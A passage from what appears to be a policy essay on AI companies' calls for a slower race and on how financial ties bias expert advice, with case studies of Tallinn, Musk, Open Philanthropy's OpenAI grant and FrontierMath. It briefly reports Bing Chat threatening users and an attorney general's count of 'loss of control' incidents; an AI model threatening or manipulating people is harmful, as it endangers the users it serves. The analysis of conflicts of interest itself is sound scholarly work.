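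*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's description of the publishing rules, which restrict the evaluators further. For example, if an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. That right is valuable because a string of refusals would itself alarm readers.

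OpenAI told its critics that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also linked the programme to the White House accord, which is much less demanding than what Altman asked for. Mowshowitz suspects that the company is retreating from the stronger promise. By the end of November, Anthropic had largely kept its commitment with one evaluator, and OpenAI had partly kept its own.

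### Why leaders ask for a slower race

Amodei, Altman and Pachocki may simply be worried. More than a thousand of their colleagues signed the July letter, and both companies have given up some time or revenue. Critics of Anthropic reply that it doesn't follow its caution to the obvious conclusion. Amodei wrote that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks he would notice in time.

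Worried leaders may also feel unable to act alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the American companies were converging on the view that a slowdown might be necessary but that no single lab could undertake one by itself. This would explain why Anthropic imposes a wait of 14 days on itself and recommends 60 to 90 for everybody. But a company that wanted only to look responsible might do the same, since the short wait barely delays it and Congress may never pass the long one. The two motives could be distinguished if a competitor accepted a longer wait and let evaluators verify it, because a company held back only by competition should then lengthen its own wait without a law requiring it.

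Competition only partly explains why Amodei rejects a pause. One of his reasons is the danger of authoritarian states getting ahead, but he also cites AI's benefits and his belief that it can be safe, which would apply even if China stopped too. Mowshowitz wants him to say directly whether he would accept an indefinite pause that bound everyone. His answer would show whether competition is the main obstacle or he thinks the risks of continuing are worth taking.

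Other critics think companies are protecting their position. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, objects that rules which only firms with large legal teams can satisfy let the incumbents "close the club behind them". Alberto mentions the suspicion that the September essay was marketing before Anthropic sold shares to the public. The company listed its shares in November and announced the training delay afterwards, so the delay, at least, was not marketing for the sale. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the share price rose by about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. This suggests that looking careful did not hurt Anthropic with investors, but one morning's trading is weak evidence, particularly for a volatile new share.

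The details of the law would be more revealing. A company that wanted to protect its lead would favour expensive paperwork for every developer and a speed limit that kept competitors in their present order. A waiting period that, like Anthropic's own rule, applied only to models that advance the frontier would instead let companies that were behind catch up while the leader waited. If Anthropic lobbied to extend the wait to those companies, or to exempt its own most profitable uses, Le Pogam's explanation would look much stronger.

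OpenAI's pauses mostly followed its accidents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company also faces a lawsuit from California, whose attorney general describes the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A company that reacts only to incidents and lawsuits will probably return to full speed once it has repaired the fault and the attention has faded. Anthropic's delay does not fit this pattern if Amodei is right that no incident prompted it, though the summer's events clearly shaped his thinking.

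The earliest test will come in January 2027. If Anthropic finds that its security still falls short and keeps waiting while Google launches another model, it will be accepting a real competitive disadvantage for the sake of caution. If it starts training on schedule, outsiders will learn very little unless it publishes the targets it set for itself and METR confirms that it met them.

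## How a stake in the outcome can bend advice

Suppose the chief executive of an AI company tells an existential-risk institute that the world should steer AI instead of halting it. Her salary, shares and colleagues' jobs depend on the company continuing to train models. She may be honest and right, but she would very likely give the same advice if it were wrong, so the institute learns less from it than it would from the same advice given by an equally knowledgeable person with no stake in the outcome.

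The same caution applies to the leaders who called for slower progress in 2026, because a company can sometimes gain from a slowdown too. How much to discount such advice depends on how interests affect it, and most of these effects don't require lying.

### From interest to advice

An interest can affect advice before anyone speaks, by influencing who is chosen to give it. Suppose a company has 40 safety researchers, ten of whom privately think it should stop training new models, and an institute invites four of the 40 to a workshop. If managers choose the four, they may send none of the ten. Even a random choice would leave out all ten about 30 per cent of the time. If none of the ten attend, the institute will misjudge what the company's researchers believe, even if the four who do attend say exactly what they think.

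Companies have selected academic partners in a similar way. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of the 2020 American election that Meta, the owner of Facebook, ran with university researchers. The two academic leaders already had ties to Meta. They could choose their team only from people who had taken part in an earlier Meta project, and Meta had to approve every experiment. The project's independent observer called this "independence by permission".

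Funders also influence which questions researchers ask. An analysis cited in *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* found that 40 per cent of research projects sponsored by the food industry dealt with lack of exercise and 10 per cent with highly processed food. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) reports that the tobacco companies' research council paid for basic cancer science and for work on whether keeping pet birds causes lung disease. Much of the council's research was good, but most of it did not concern the effects of smoking. The 2018 report on malicious uses of AI left out competition between developers, which may be a similar case, though nobody has shown that its company authors wanted the omission.

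When a company controls the data, outsiders may not notice what is missing. Academics in a data-sharing programme with Facebook waited almost two years for the data. They had published several papers before anyone discovered that the data left out nearly half of the users whose political preferences were known. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no sign that Facebook did this on purpose. But a company has little reason to look hard for an error that does it no harm, and the academics had no other source to check the data against.

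Companies can also keep unwelcome results to themselves. Suppose a company tests ten safeguards that do nothing, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false success. The chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If the company publishes only a false success, readers will see an honest report of a well-run experiment and wrongly conclude that the safeguard works. Facebook employees published a study in which hate speech fell after the company banned several important accounts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no published Facebook study of a failed measure against hate speech, although the company must surely have tried some.

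AI companies can similarly choose whether to disclose the causes of accidents. In February 2023, users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). An institute that asked a Microsoft engineer about such failures would probably not have got an answer either, because technology companies generally make their scientists sign non-disclosure agreements.

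Researchers must also decide how strong a result must be before they report an effect. In a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being, Meta's researchers accepted results that chance alone would produce up to 10 per cent of the time. The election study used a much stricter standard. Leaving the platform seemed to reduce votes for Donald Trump by 2.6 per cent, but after correcting for the number of outcomes tested, the researchers reported that this was not significant. It would have counted as an effect under the looser standard. The correction is good practice and couldn't be called misconduct, but applying strict standards to possible harms and loose ones to benefits creates a bias.

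A funder can change a whole field without changing any scientist's mind. Suppose 100 scientists study whether a company's product is harmful. Fifty use a method that finds harm in 30 per cent of studies, and fifty use one that finds it in 60 per cent. In each round, the company renews only the grants of scientists who found no harm. After three rounds, about 17 scientists using the less sensitive method still have grants, compared with about three using the more sensitive one. Something like this happened in heart research. Drug companies supported scientists whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective, and the money often helped make those scientists prominent. A large trial later found that some of the drugs increased deaths.

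Sincere belief may be the most important influence on company leaders. Someone who thinks AI companies should stop is unlikely to apply for a job at one, and an employee who comes to think so may resign. Those who stay hear the company's arguments every day from people they like and respect. Asking them to put their interests aside does not help much, since they don't know their interests are influencing them.

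### Why steering suits a company

Advice to steer AI rather than halt it is convenient for an AI company, whether or not the advice is right, because the company can keep selling its models and training new ones. Governments and institutes will also keep asking the company for help, since steering requires people who understand the technology, while a halt mainly requires inspectors. Steering is also hard to define, so a company that spends 2 per cent of its budget on safety and 98 per cent on making its models more capable can still say that it is steering.

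Calls to wait for better evidence before regulating AI are convenient in the same way. Casper and colleagues point out that industries used this argument to delay action on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. AI companies hold much of the evidence and decide how much of it to release, which weakens an argument that sounds reasonable. Casper and colleagues also found that a paper calling for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose the company affiliations of five of its 17 authors. The paper later included a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not specify which ones.

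None of this refutes the argument for steering, because its premises are true or false whoever states them. Smoke alarms save lives, even though the companies that make them profit when people believe so. If a gene-drive company says that a daisy-chain drive will stop spreading, a biologist can check the claim using the rules of inheritance, whatever the company's motives.

Fewer of the premises about frontier AI can be checked this way. The formula's answer for the best delay depends heavily on *r*, the yearly rate at which preparation reduces the danger. A company leader who says that researchers can learn little about safety until they have stronger models is in effect saying that *r* is low for now, which favours pressing ahead. The claim may well be true, but most of the people best placed to judge it work for companies that want to build those models, and a biased estimate of *r* will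 bias the formula's answer.

### How common the ties are

Researchers' ties to companies are much easier to count than to trace to any effect. Abdalla and Abdalla searched public web pages and CVs to find out which of 267 computer science professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto had received money from any of 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could establish, 77, or 52 per cent, had received a grant or award from at least one of the companies. When they also counted past jobs, internships and support during graduate study, the figure rose to 125 of 148, or 84 per cent.

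These percentages leave out the many professors who published too little about their funding. If none of the 118 professors whose funding is unknown had received a grant, the figure would be 29 per cent instead of 52, and if all of them had, it would be 73. Among professors who had written about the ethics of AI, 32 of the 33 with known histories had some financial tie, but this measure counts a summer internship 15 years ago the same as a large current grant.

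*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) uses a narrower measure, company employment, for research on how computers process language, the field that produced chatbots. Of the 58,687 papers it covers, 27.65 per cent had at least one author employed by a company. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018 but was more than a third in 2024. It was 35 per cent at one of the main conferences, where researchers most want to publish, and 18 per cent at workshops. Bosten and Kleinberg define every company affiliation as a conflict of interest, and say that this does not show that anyone acted on it. Readers can also see these affiliations on the first page of each paper.

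Undisclosed ties are more worrying. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles about social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They looked for authors who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received money from them, or written papers with their employees, within the three to five years that the journals' disclosure rules cover. They found such ties for 49 per cent of the articles, but only 20 per cent disclosed any. Of 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had ties.

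About a third of the 80 academic editors who judged the articles also had ties, as did about 30 per cent of the 82 reviewers whose names the journals had published. If anonymous reviewers resemble the named ones, about 80 per cent of the articles had at least one author, editor or reviewer with a tie. This measure is broad enough to count a scientist who wrote one paper with a Microsoft employee two years ago, even if her new article is about Facebook. But the public records used to find ties probably missed many of them. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared these records with the editors' CVs, the records showed only 14 per cent of the years in which companies had funded the editors.

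Most of the 1,210 authors had no company ties. The top tenth accounted for 79 per cent of all the years of company funding and collaboration. Authors with six or more articles in these journals almost always had a tie. An institute looking for advice can therefore find plenty of independent researchers, but the most prominent ones are the least likely to be independent.

The study also contains a hint that companies may influence what scientists choose to study. Company ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms themselves work. One would expect this pattern if companies preferred to study users' mistakes instead of their own designs. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had changed scientists' interests or had found scientists who already shared theirs.

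### Whether funding changes findings

Detecting bias requires comparing what funded and unfunded researchers conclude about similar questions. Medicine is the best place to do this because it has thousands of trials, most of which name their sponsors. Cochrane, an organisation that evaluates medical evidence, combined 75 papers making such comparisons in its 2017 review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

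Manufacturer-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a treatment worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The evidence on harmful side effects was too limited to show whether sponsored studies differed from others.

The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks of quality, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who was getting the treatment. But their conclusions matched their own results less often. Companies can also choose an easy comparison, since a drug that does better than a placebo can still be worse than a competitor's product. A 2006 overview found that most industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs, or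 a different dose of the same drug.

Some of the difference may be innocent, since companies try to test only drugs they have good reason to think will work. Cochrane still concluded that there was an industry bias that the standard checks do not detect. But of 11 studies of sponsorship in surgery, five found a link with positive results and six did not, according to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*.

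Much larger differences appear where honest results would threaten an industry's main product. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero compared 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with ten of the other 75. The quality of the articles did not explain the difference. According to *Big tobacco's dirty tricks*, a 2019 analysis of research on e-cigarettes showed that 95.1 per cent of studies without financial conflicts found potential harm, compared with 7.7 per cent of those that the tobacco industry had funded.

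Food research fits the same pattern on a smaller scale. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses an analysis of studies of milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. None of the 16 intervention studies funded entirely by industry reached an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the other 19. If funding made no difference, the chance that all seven would fall among those 19 would be less than 1 per cent.

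### How far medicine and tobacco carry over

Nobody has made a comparable measurement for advice about halting AI. A drug trial addresses a narrow question about an existing product, and other scientists can repeat the trial. Whether the world should halt AI is one question about the future, and nobody yet knows who has answered it correctly. It would therefore be wrong to apply a figure such as the Cochrane review's 1.27 to company leaders.

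The tobacco comparison is even less exact. Internal documents released through lawsuits in the 1990s showed that tobacco companies had funded science to create doubt. Abdalla and Abdalla have no such documents for technology companies and do not claim that these companies are trying to corrupt research. They also acknowledge that most people think technology has done more good than harm.

Unlike tobacco executives, who always gained from making their product seem safer, an AI executive may gain from making hers seem more dangerous, since a model that could threaten civilisation could also do a great deal of profitable work. Several AI leaders have warned publicly about extinction, and in the 2023 survey of safety practices, respondents from the laboratories were more favourable to the proposals than academics were. Both are the opposite of what we would expect if AI companies behaved exactly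 like tobacco companies.

AI is harder to study than tobacco in one respect. Epidemiologists could compare smokers with non-smokers without a cigarette company's help, but researchers who want to know what an unreleased model can do have to ask its developer. The lessons about data, unpublished results and the choice of questions therefore carry over well to AI, and probably apply with more force. The size of the resulting bias is still unknown.

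### How much to discount interested advice

Probability theory shows how an adviser's interests should affect what a listener concludes. Suppose an institute starts with even odds on whether a halt is needed. An independent adviser says "no halt is needed" 90 per cent of the time when no halt is needed and 20 per cent of the time when one is. In 200 cases, split evenly between the two, she would say it 110 times and be right 90 times. Her advice should therefore raise the institute's belief that no halt is needed from 50 per cent to about 82.

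Now suppose the adviser runs an AI company. She also says "no halt" 90 per cent of the time when that is the right advice, but she says it 60 per cent of the time when it is wrong. She is right in 90 of every 150 cases in which she says it, so the institute's belief should rise only to 60 per cent.

The independent adviser's advice multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, and the company leader's by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. This *likelihood ratio* measures how strong the advice is as evidence. Advice from four company leaders who had formed their opinions separately would multiply the odds by 1.5⁴, or about 5, slightly more than advice from one independent adviser. If all four had simply accepted the same internal report, their combined advice would be little stronger as evidence than one leader's.

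The company leader's advice against a halt still raises the institute's belief that a halt is unnecessary, even after the institute discounts it, though by a smaller amount. It is therefore a mistake to conclude that a halt must be needed because a company opposes one. That conclusion would follow only if company leaders opposed a halt more often when it was needed than when it was not, which seems unlikely.

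The figures of 20 and 60 per cent are invented, but the passive-smoking reviews provide real ones. Passive smoking is harmful, yet authors without tobacco ties concluded that it was "not harmful" 13 per cent of the time, and authors with ties did so 94 per cent of the time. Suppose both groups would have said it 95 per cent of the time had it been true. A reader who started from even odds should then have been 88 per cent confident that passive smoking was harmless after reading "not harmful" from an author without ties. After reading it from an author with ties, the reader should have been barely more than 50 per cent confident, so that article was almost worthless as testimony, even if it was well written.

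An institute can rely less on company leaders by asking them for evidence instead of opinions. A leader's claim that her model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon is weak evidence by itself. Her motives matter much less if she lets independent virologists repeat her company's tests, but they still matter somewhat because she may have chosen which tests to offer.

### Advice that seems to go against interest

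People tend to believe a company leader more when she says something that could cost her money. The calculation supports this, but only under an easily overlooked condition. The institute starts out 50 per cent confident that a halt is needed, and the table shows its confidence after an adviser says that one is.

| Adviser | Says "halt" when one is needed | Says "halt" when none is needed | Belief that a halt is needed |
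|---|---|---|---|
| Independent adviser | 80% | 10% | 89% |
| Company leader, as above | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| Company leader who rarely raises false alarms | 40% | 2% | 95% |

The company leader in the second row is less convincing than the independent adviser, even though she is speaking against her interest. She calls for a halt less often than the adviser does when one is needed, and just as often when it is not. Her call is unusually strong evidence only if she would almost never make it without good reason, as in the last row. The institute therefore has to consider what other reasons she might have, such as wanting publicity or expecting that no government will act on her request.

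She might also benefit from what she is asking for. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation because it can keep out competitors. Economists call it *regulatory capture* when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control.

Suppose a new law makes every AI developer spend £20 million a year on audits. That is 0.2 per cent of sales for a company that sells £10 billion a year, but half of sales for a start-up that sells £40 million, so the start-up closes. If its customers move to the large company, which keeps 60 per cent of their £40 million as profit, the large company gains £24 million a year, £4 million more than its audits cost. Its chief executive can truthfully tell Congress that her company is willing to bear the cost of safety.

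The law may still be a good one. The economist Bruce Yandle pointed out in 1983 that both Baptists and bootleggers in the American South favoured a ban on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because it closed the legal shops. The bootleggers' support didn't make the Baptists' case stronger or weaker, but it gave legislators a reason to read the details of the ban carefully.

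A proposal's details often show whether it goes against a company's interest. If the audit law exempts every developer with sales below £100 million, the start-up survives and the large company simply loses £20 million. The large company's support is then better evidence of real concern, although the company might also support a mild law hoping to avoid a stricter one.

Regulatory capture can happen without a bribe or even a selfish motive. For example, an agency with 20 engineers might have to decide which safety tests to require. If only the companies have run such tests on the most powerful models, the agency will ask them which are practical. The companies may recommend the tests they already use, partly because they know these work. After a few years, the rules would closely resemble what the companies were already doing, and the agency's engineers, some of whom hope to work in the industry,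 would see nothing odd about it. Casper and colleagues want early regulation to focus on producing evidence about AI risks, which would make an agency less dependent on what companies choose to tell it.

### The cost of excluding companies, and everybody else's interests

An institute that refused advice from anyone with a financial stake would avoid these problems but lose a lot of knowledge. Suppose an academic who has never seen an unreleased model says "no halt" 60 per cent of the time when that is right and 45 per cent of the time when it is wrong. She has no financial interest, but her limited knowledge also makes her advice unreliable. It raises the institute's confidence in that answer only from 50 to 57 per cent, less than the company leader's advice does.

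Bak-Coleman and colleagues are strong critics of industry influence, but their 2025 article rejects an absolute firewall between industry and universities because companies have data that academics cannot get elsewhere. The AI researchers whom Bo and colleagues interviewed also valued companies' data and talent, though some distrusted company research. A policy manager at a non-profit objected that people believe this research because they assume the companies have the best scientists.

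Defenders of company advisers add that everybody has interests. A professor wants grants and the respect of her colleagues. A campaigner who has said for ten years that AI will kill everyone would find it embarrassing to change his mind. An existential-risk institute would have trouble raising money if people came to think the risk was tiny. *A literature review of non-financial conflicts of interest in healthcare research* found that 198 of 206 articles on the subject supported treating such non-financial interests as conflicts of interest.

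Bero and another researcher, Quinn Grundy, disagree. In *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (Bero and Grundy, 2016), they argue that confusing conflicts of interest with interests in general makes the real conflicts harder to manage. They begin with a 2005 Scottish case that a lifelong smoker's side lost to Imperial Tobacco. The judge thought the company's well-paid expert witnesses were less biased than the other side's unpaid experts. Counting every strong belief as a conflict of interest can easily lead people to trust those with the most to gain.

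Researchers have also studied non-financial interests less than financial ones, though *Understanding “interests”* describes growing evidence that they can cause problems. Non-financial interests may do less harm in a large group, because professors' beliefs vary, whereas a financial stake tends to push everyone at a company in the same direction.

But this defence does not work very well for existential-risk institutes and campaign groups. Most people who join them already believe that the danger is large, so their errors are probably correlated too. An institute that discounts a company's advice for this reason should also discount its own colleagues' opinions, though not necessarily by the same amount. Companies are inconsistent too. According to Abdalla and Abdalla, Google once dismissed a campaign group's critical research on the grounds that Oracle, another technology company, had funded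 the group.

Advice from a campaigner is most informative when it surprises his supporters. Suppose a campaigner for a halt says "no halt is needed" 40 per cent of the time when that is true and 5 per cent of the time when it is false. If he says it, an institute that started at even odds should be 89 per cent confident that he is right, which is more confident than it should be if the independent adviser had said it.

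## Documented conflicts of interest and the rules that address them

Listeners can discount advice for a conflict of interest only if they know about the conflict. Four well-documented cases differ widely in how much the people involved disclosed and when. In one, a donor talks openly about his stake in an AI company, while in another, a research group could not name its sponsor until the sponsor agreed.

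### Jaan Tallinn's investments

Tallinn, a co-founder of CSER and FLI and a donor to other institutes in the field, owns part of Anthropic. He also invested early in DeepMind and sat on its board. In 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million, and he invested again in 2022. CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo* reports Forbes's estimate that he invested about $60 million in total and still owned 1.15 per cent of the company when it went public in November 2026. At the offer price, his stake was worth $15.6 billion, about 260 times what he paid. The exact size of the stake is not public, according to NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity*.

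Tallinn discussed these investments publicly and at length in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023). But in 2025 CSER still described its co-founder only as an "active angel investor" and a partner in an investment firm, without naming any AI company. A biography for a 2023 conference in Singapore mentioned his former seat on DeepMind's board but left out Anthropic. Readers of CSER's work on AI should not have to search for the connection, even though a quick search would have found it.

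Critics object that Tallinn's money helps build the technology he warns about. Tallinn also saw the problem, telling Semafor that it was great to have a company focused on safety, but that "this is proliferation", because another competitor might speed up the race. He said he wanted "to displace money that doesn't care". If he had not invested, somebody less worried about safety might have done so, and he can spend the returns on AI safety non-profits, according to *WSJ*, an ERR News summary of a Wall Street Journal report. The first part of this answer is the familiar argument that somebody will build the technology anyway, which is hard to check because nobody knows what the other investor would have done.

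By 2023 Tallinn thought the strategy had failed. He was disappointed that Anthropic and the other companies he had funded did not sign FLI's letter calling for a six-month pause, and he wanted governments to cap the computing power companies may use to train new models. Such a cap would have limited Anthropic too. He had also been warning about AI for more than a decade before Anthropic existed, so his shares in the company cannot explain the warnings.

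Nobody has shown that Tallinn's investment in Anthropic changed CSER's research or his advice to CSER, but it could have subtly affected how he compares companies. He called Anthropic "way more safety conscious than any of the labs that I've seen". That may well be true, but an institute should want that assessment from someone who owns no shares in the company.

Forbes puts his fortune at a little over $20 billion, so his Anthropic shares make up roughly three quarters of it. If their price halved, he would lose almost 40 per cent of his wealth. An institute that depends on his donations therefore has an indirect interest in Anthropic's success, even if he never asks for anything in return and would be delighted if the institute recommended a halt.

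This problem will probably spread. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Much of that may go to non-profits connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and has long funded work on AI risk. When the news outlet Transformer wrote about this in *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, it disclosed partway through the article that its main funder was Coefficient Giving, one of the grant-makers discussed. That is a good way to disclose a tie because readers learn of it when they need it.

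### Elon Musk's changing interests

Musk joined CSER's advisory board in 2014 and paid for FLI's research grants. He then helped to found OpenAI in December 2015 and founded xAI in 2023. When CSER welcomed him, it listed his work on cars, rockets and solar energy. He did not run an AI company at the time, but in June 2014 he had told the television channel CNBC that he had invested in DeepMind and Vicarious, mainly to keep an eye on AI rather than to make money. Google had bought DeepMind by then, but CSER could have mentioned his current interest in Vicarious.

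The bigger conflict arose later, when a man who had joined CSER's board as a worried outsider co-founded one of the leading AI developers. It is unclear when he left the board, and therefore whether the two roles overlapped. A disclosure that is complete when an adviser joins can be badly out of date two years later.

OpenAI dealt with a similar problem more openly in February 2018, when it announced that Musk would leave its board to avoid a potential future conflict of interest as Tesla did more work on AI. Emails that OpenAI later published show that he and the other founders had also quarrelled over who would control the organisation, so the conflict of interest was at most part of the reason he left.

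The sharpest criticism of Musk concerns FLI's 2023 letter. He signed as the head of SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter, but he had registered xAI in Nevada about two weeks before FLI published it. A six-month pause on models more powerful than GPT-4 would have given a new company time to catch up with OpenAI. In July 2023, Musk said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic, so he would try to build AI in a good way himself. He had been calling for regulation since 2014, long before he could have gained from such a pause.

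There is no public evidence that Musk influenced the text of the letter or CSER's research. His name brought the letter a lot of attention, and readers might have weighed his support differently had they known about xAI. Knowing about it would not have given them a reason to discount the 30,000 or so other signatures.

### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. As part of the arrangement, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and shared responsibility for overseeing its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) gives this influence as the main reason for the grant. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to argue for more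 research on alignment.

The same announcement disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy said it regarded OpenAI and DeepMind as the two best organisations for such a partnership. It based this judgement largely on the views of its technical advisers, at least two of whom worked for OpenAI. OpenAI's staff also reviewed the announcement before Open Philanthropy published it.

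Critics have called these ties an obvious conflict of interest and blamed the grant for helping a company that later sped up the AI race. Open Philanthropy's general answer is that its staff often know the people in their fields, and that refusing every grant with a personal connection "would force us to pass over some of our best chances at impact". This argument was reasonable in 2017, when very few people worked on AI safety and most of them knew one another.

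In August 2017, five months after the grant, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing such connections. Under its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, staff instead report them to the colleagues who decide on each grant. It also took most of the older disclosures off its website, partly because some seemed to invade the privacy of staff and grantees. The OpenAI disclosure is one of the few it left up. The new policy is defensible because the people who decide on a grant need this information most, but outsiders can no longer check whether they use it well.

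It is hard to tell whether the friendships influenced the decision. Open Philanthropy gave other reasons for the grant, including the chance that AI would transform the world within 20 years and that OpenAI would then be extraordinarily important. The prediction about OpenAI turned out to be right. It is just as hard to tell whether Karnofsky's presence on the board made OpenAI safer. Open Philanthropy planned to consider this when it reviewed the partnership, but Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy, so his own organisation would be assessing his work. Transformer reports that Karnofsky has since married Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, and works there too.

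### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that measures progress in AI, announced FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematical problems. Leading models scored less than 2 per cent. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored slightly above 25 per cent. Epoch did not acknowledge OpenAI's support for the test until then, as Fortune (2025) reported the following month.

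According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI not only provided funding but also commissioned and owned 300 problems, and could see the solutions to all but 50 of them. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to others. Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's role, which it requested before the November announcement but did not receive until shortly before the launch of o3.

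A contractor who had worked on the test complained in a forum post called *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Epoch had made the contributing mathematicians sign non-disclosure agreements and told them not to email problems, so that no AI company would get the answers. Many of them did not know that OpenAI would have most of the answers. Some might have refused to take part had they known, because they wanted to help the public track dangerous abilities rather than help a company develop them.

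Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied in the same discussion. "We own this error," he wrote, adding that Epoch should have made openness with the mathematicians a condition of the contract. He said OpenAI had agreed not to train models on the problems, but only verbally. Epoch later acknowledged that the contract had always allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, without naming the company. It had told only some of them.

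No evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician believed the score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on problems OpenAI had not seen, which Epoch was still preparing. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3, which scored about 10 per cent. This does not show that OpenAI cheated, because the public version was a different model and OpenAI had probably used more computing power and an easier selection of problems in its own test.

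OpenAI could have benefited from the answers without training on them. Suppose its researchers had 40 small experimental models and wanted to know which training method improved mathematical reasoning most. Because they had the problems and answers, they could test all 40 themselves and continue with the best method. A rival without the answers would have had to ask Epoch to grade every attempt. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it did this, which is a good reason not to give one competitor the answers.

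### What each rule would have changed

A disclosure rule would have made the most difference in the FrontierMath case. If Epoch had been required to disclose its funding and OpenAI's access to the data before anyone started work, the mathematicians could have declined. For Tallinn, a similar rule would mean one more sentence on CSER's website. For Musk, the rule would have needed to require yearly updates and make him report new companies within, say, a month. It would have changed nothing at Open Philanthropy, which had already disclosed the ties.

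*Recusal*, in which a person with a conflict withdraws from a discussion or decision, would have mattered more there. Open Philanthropy could have excluded Karnofsky and the two advisers from the decision on the grant and sent someone else to sit on OpenAI's board. It could at least have asked an outsider to review the partnership. The drawback is that Karnofsky knew the subject and the people well, and a stranger might have had much less influence at OpenAI.

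A cap on each donor's share of funding reduces how much an institute would lose if it offended one of them. If a centre raises £1 million a year and caps each donor's share at 20 per cent, it can lose its largest donor and still pay four fifths of its staff. Open Philanthropy does something similar as a donor, often hesitating to provide too much of an organisation's budget. But a cap can limit the work an institute is able to do. Epoch approached several possible funders before OpenAI agreed to pay, so under a strict cap it might have produced a much smaller test or none at all. A cap also protects an institute less than it seems to if five donors each provide 20 per cent and all five made their money from Anthropic shares.

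Many research contracts bar the sponsor from vetoing publication. The FrontierMath case shows that such a clause has to cover more than results. Epoch was always free to publish a bad score for OpenAI's model, but for a time it could not disclose that OpenAI had paid for the test. The clause should protect the researchers' right to disclose who funds them and on what terms funders get data. It should also cover reviews before publication, like the one OpenAI's staff gave Open Philanthropy's announcement. In such a review, a sponsor can correct mistakes without having any power over the text, and the researchers can publish its comments alongside the final version.

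An institute can also take testimony from insiders and have other people do the drafting, as the International AI Safety Report did. Amodei and Christiano could have described OpenAI's research to Open Philanthropy in writing, and people with no connection to OpenAI could then have compared OpenAI with DeepMind and judged whether it deserved the money. The institute still gets most of what an insider knows, though the insider can choose what to leave out.

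Published dissent would probably have changed these four cases the least, because none of them is known to have involved a suppressed minority opinion. It is still useful for joint reports. If 20 people sign a report and four of them think its section on competition between companies is too mild, readers learn more from a one-page dissent than from a compromise sentence that all 20 can accept. A dissent also gives company employees an honourable alternative to blocking the report.

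### What disclosure alone does not do

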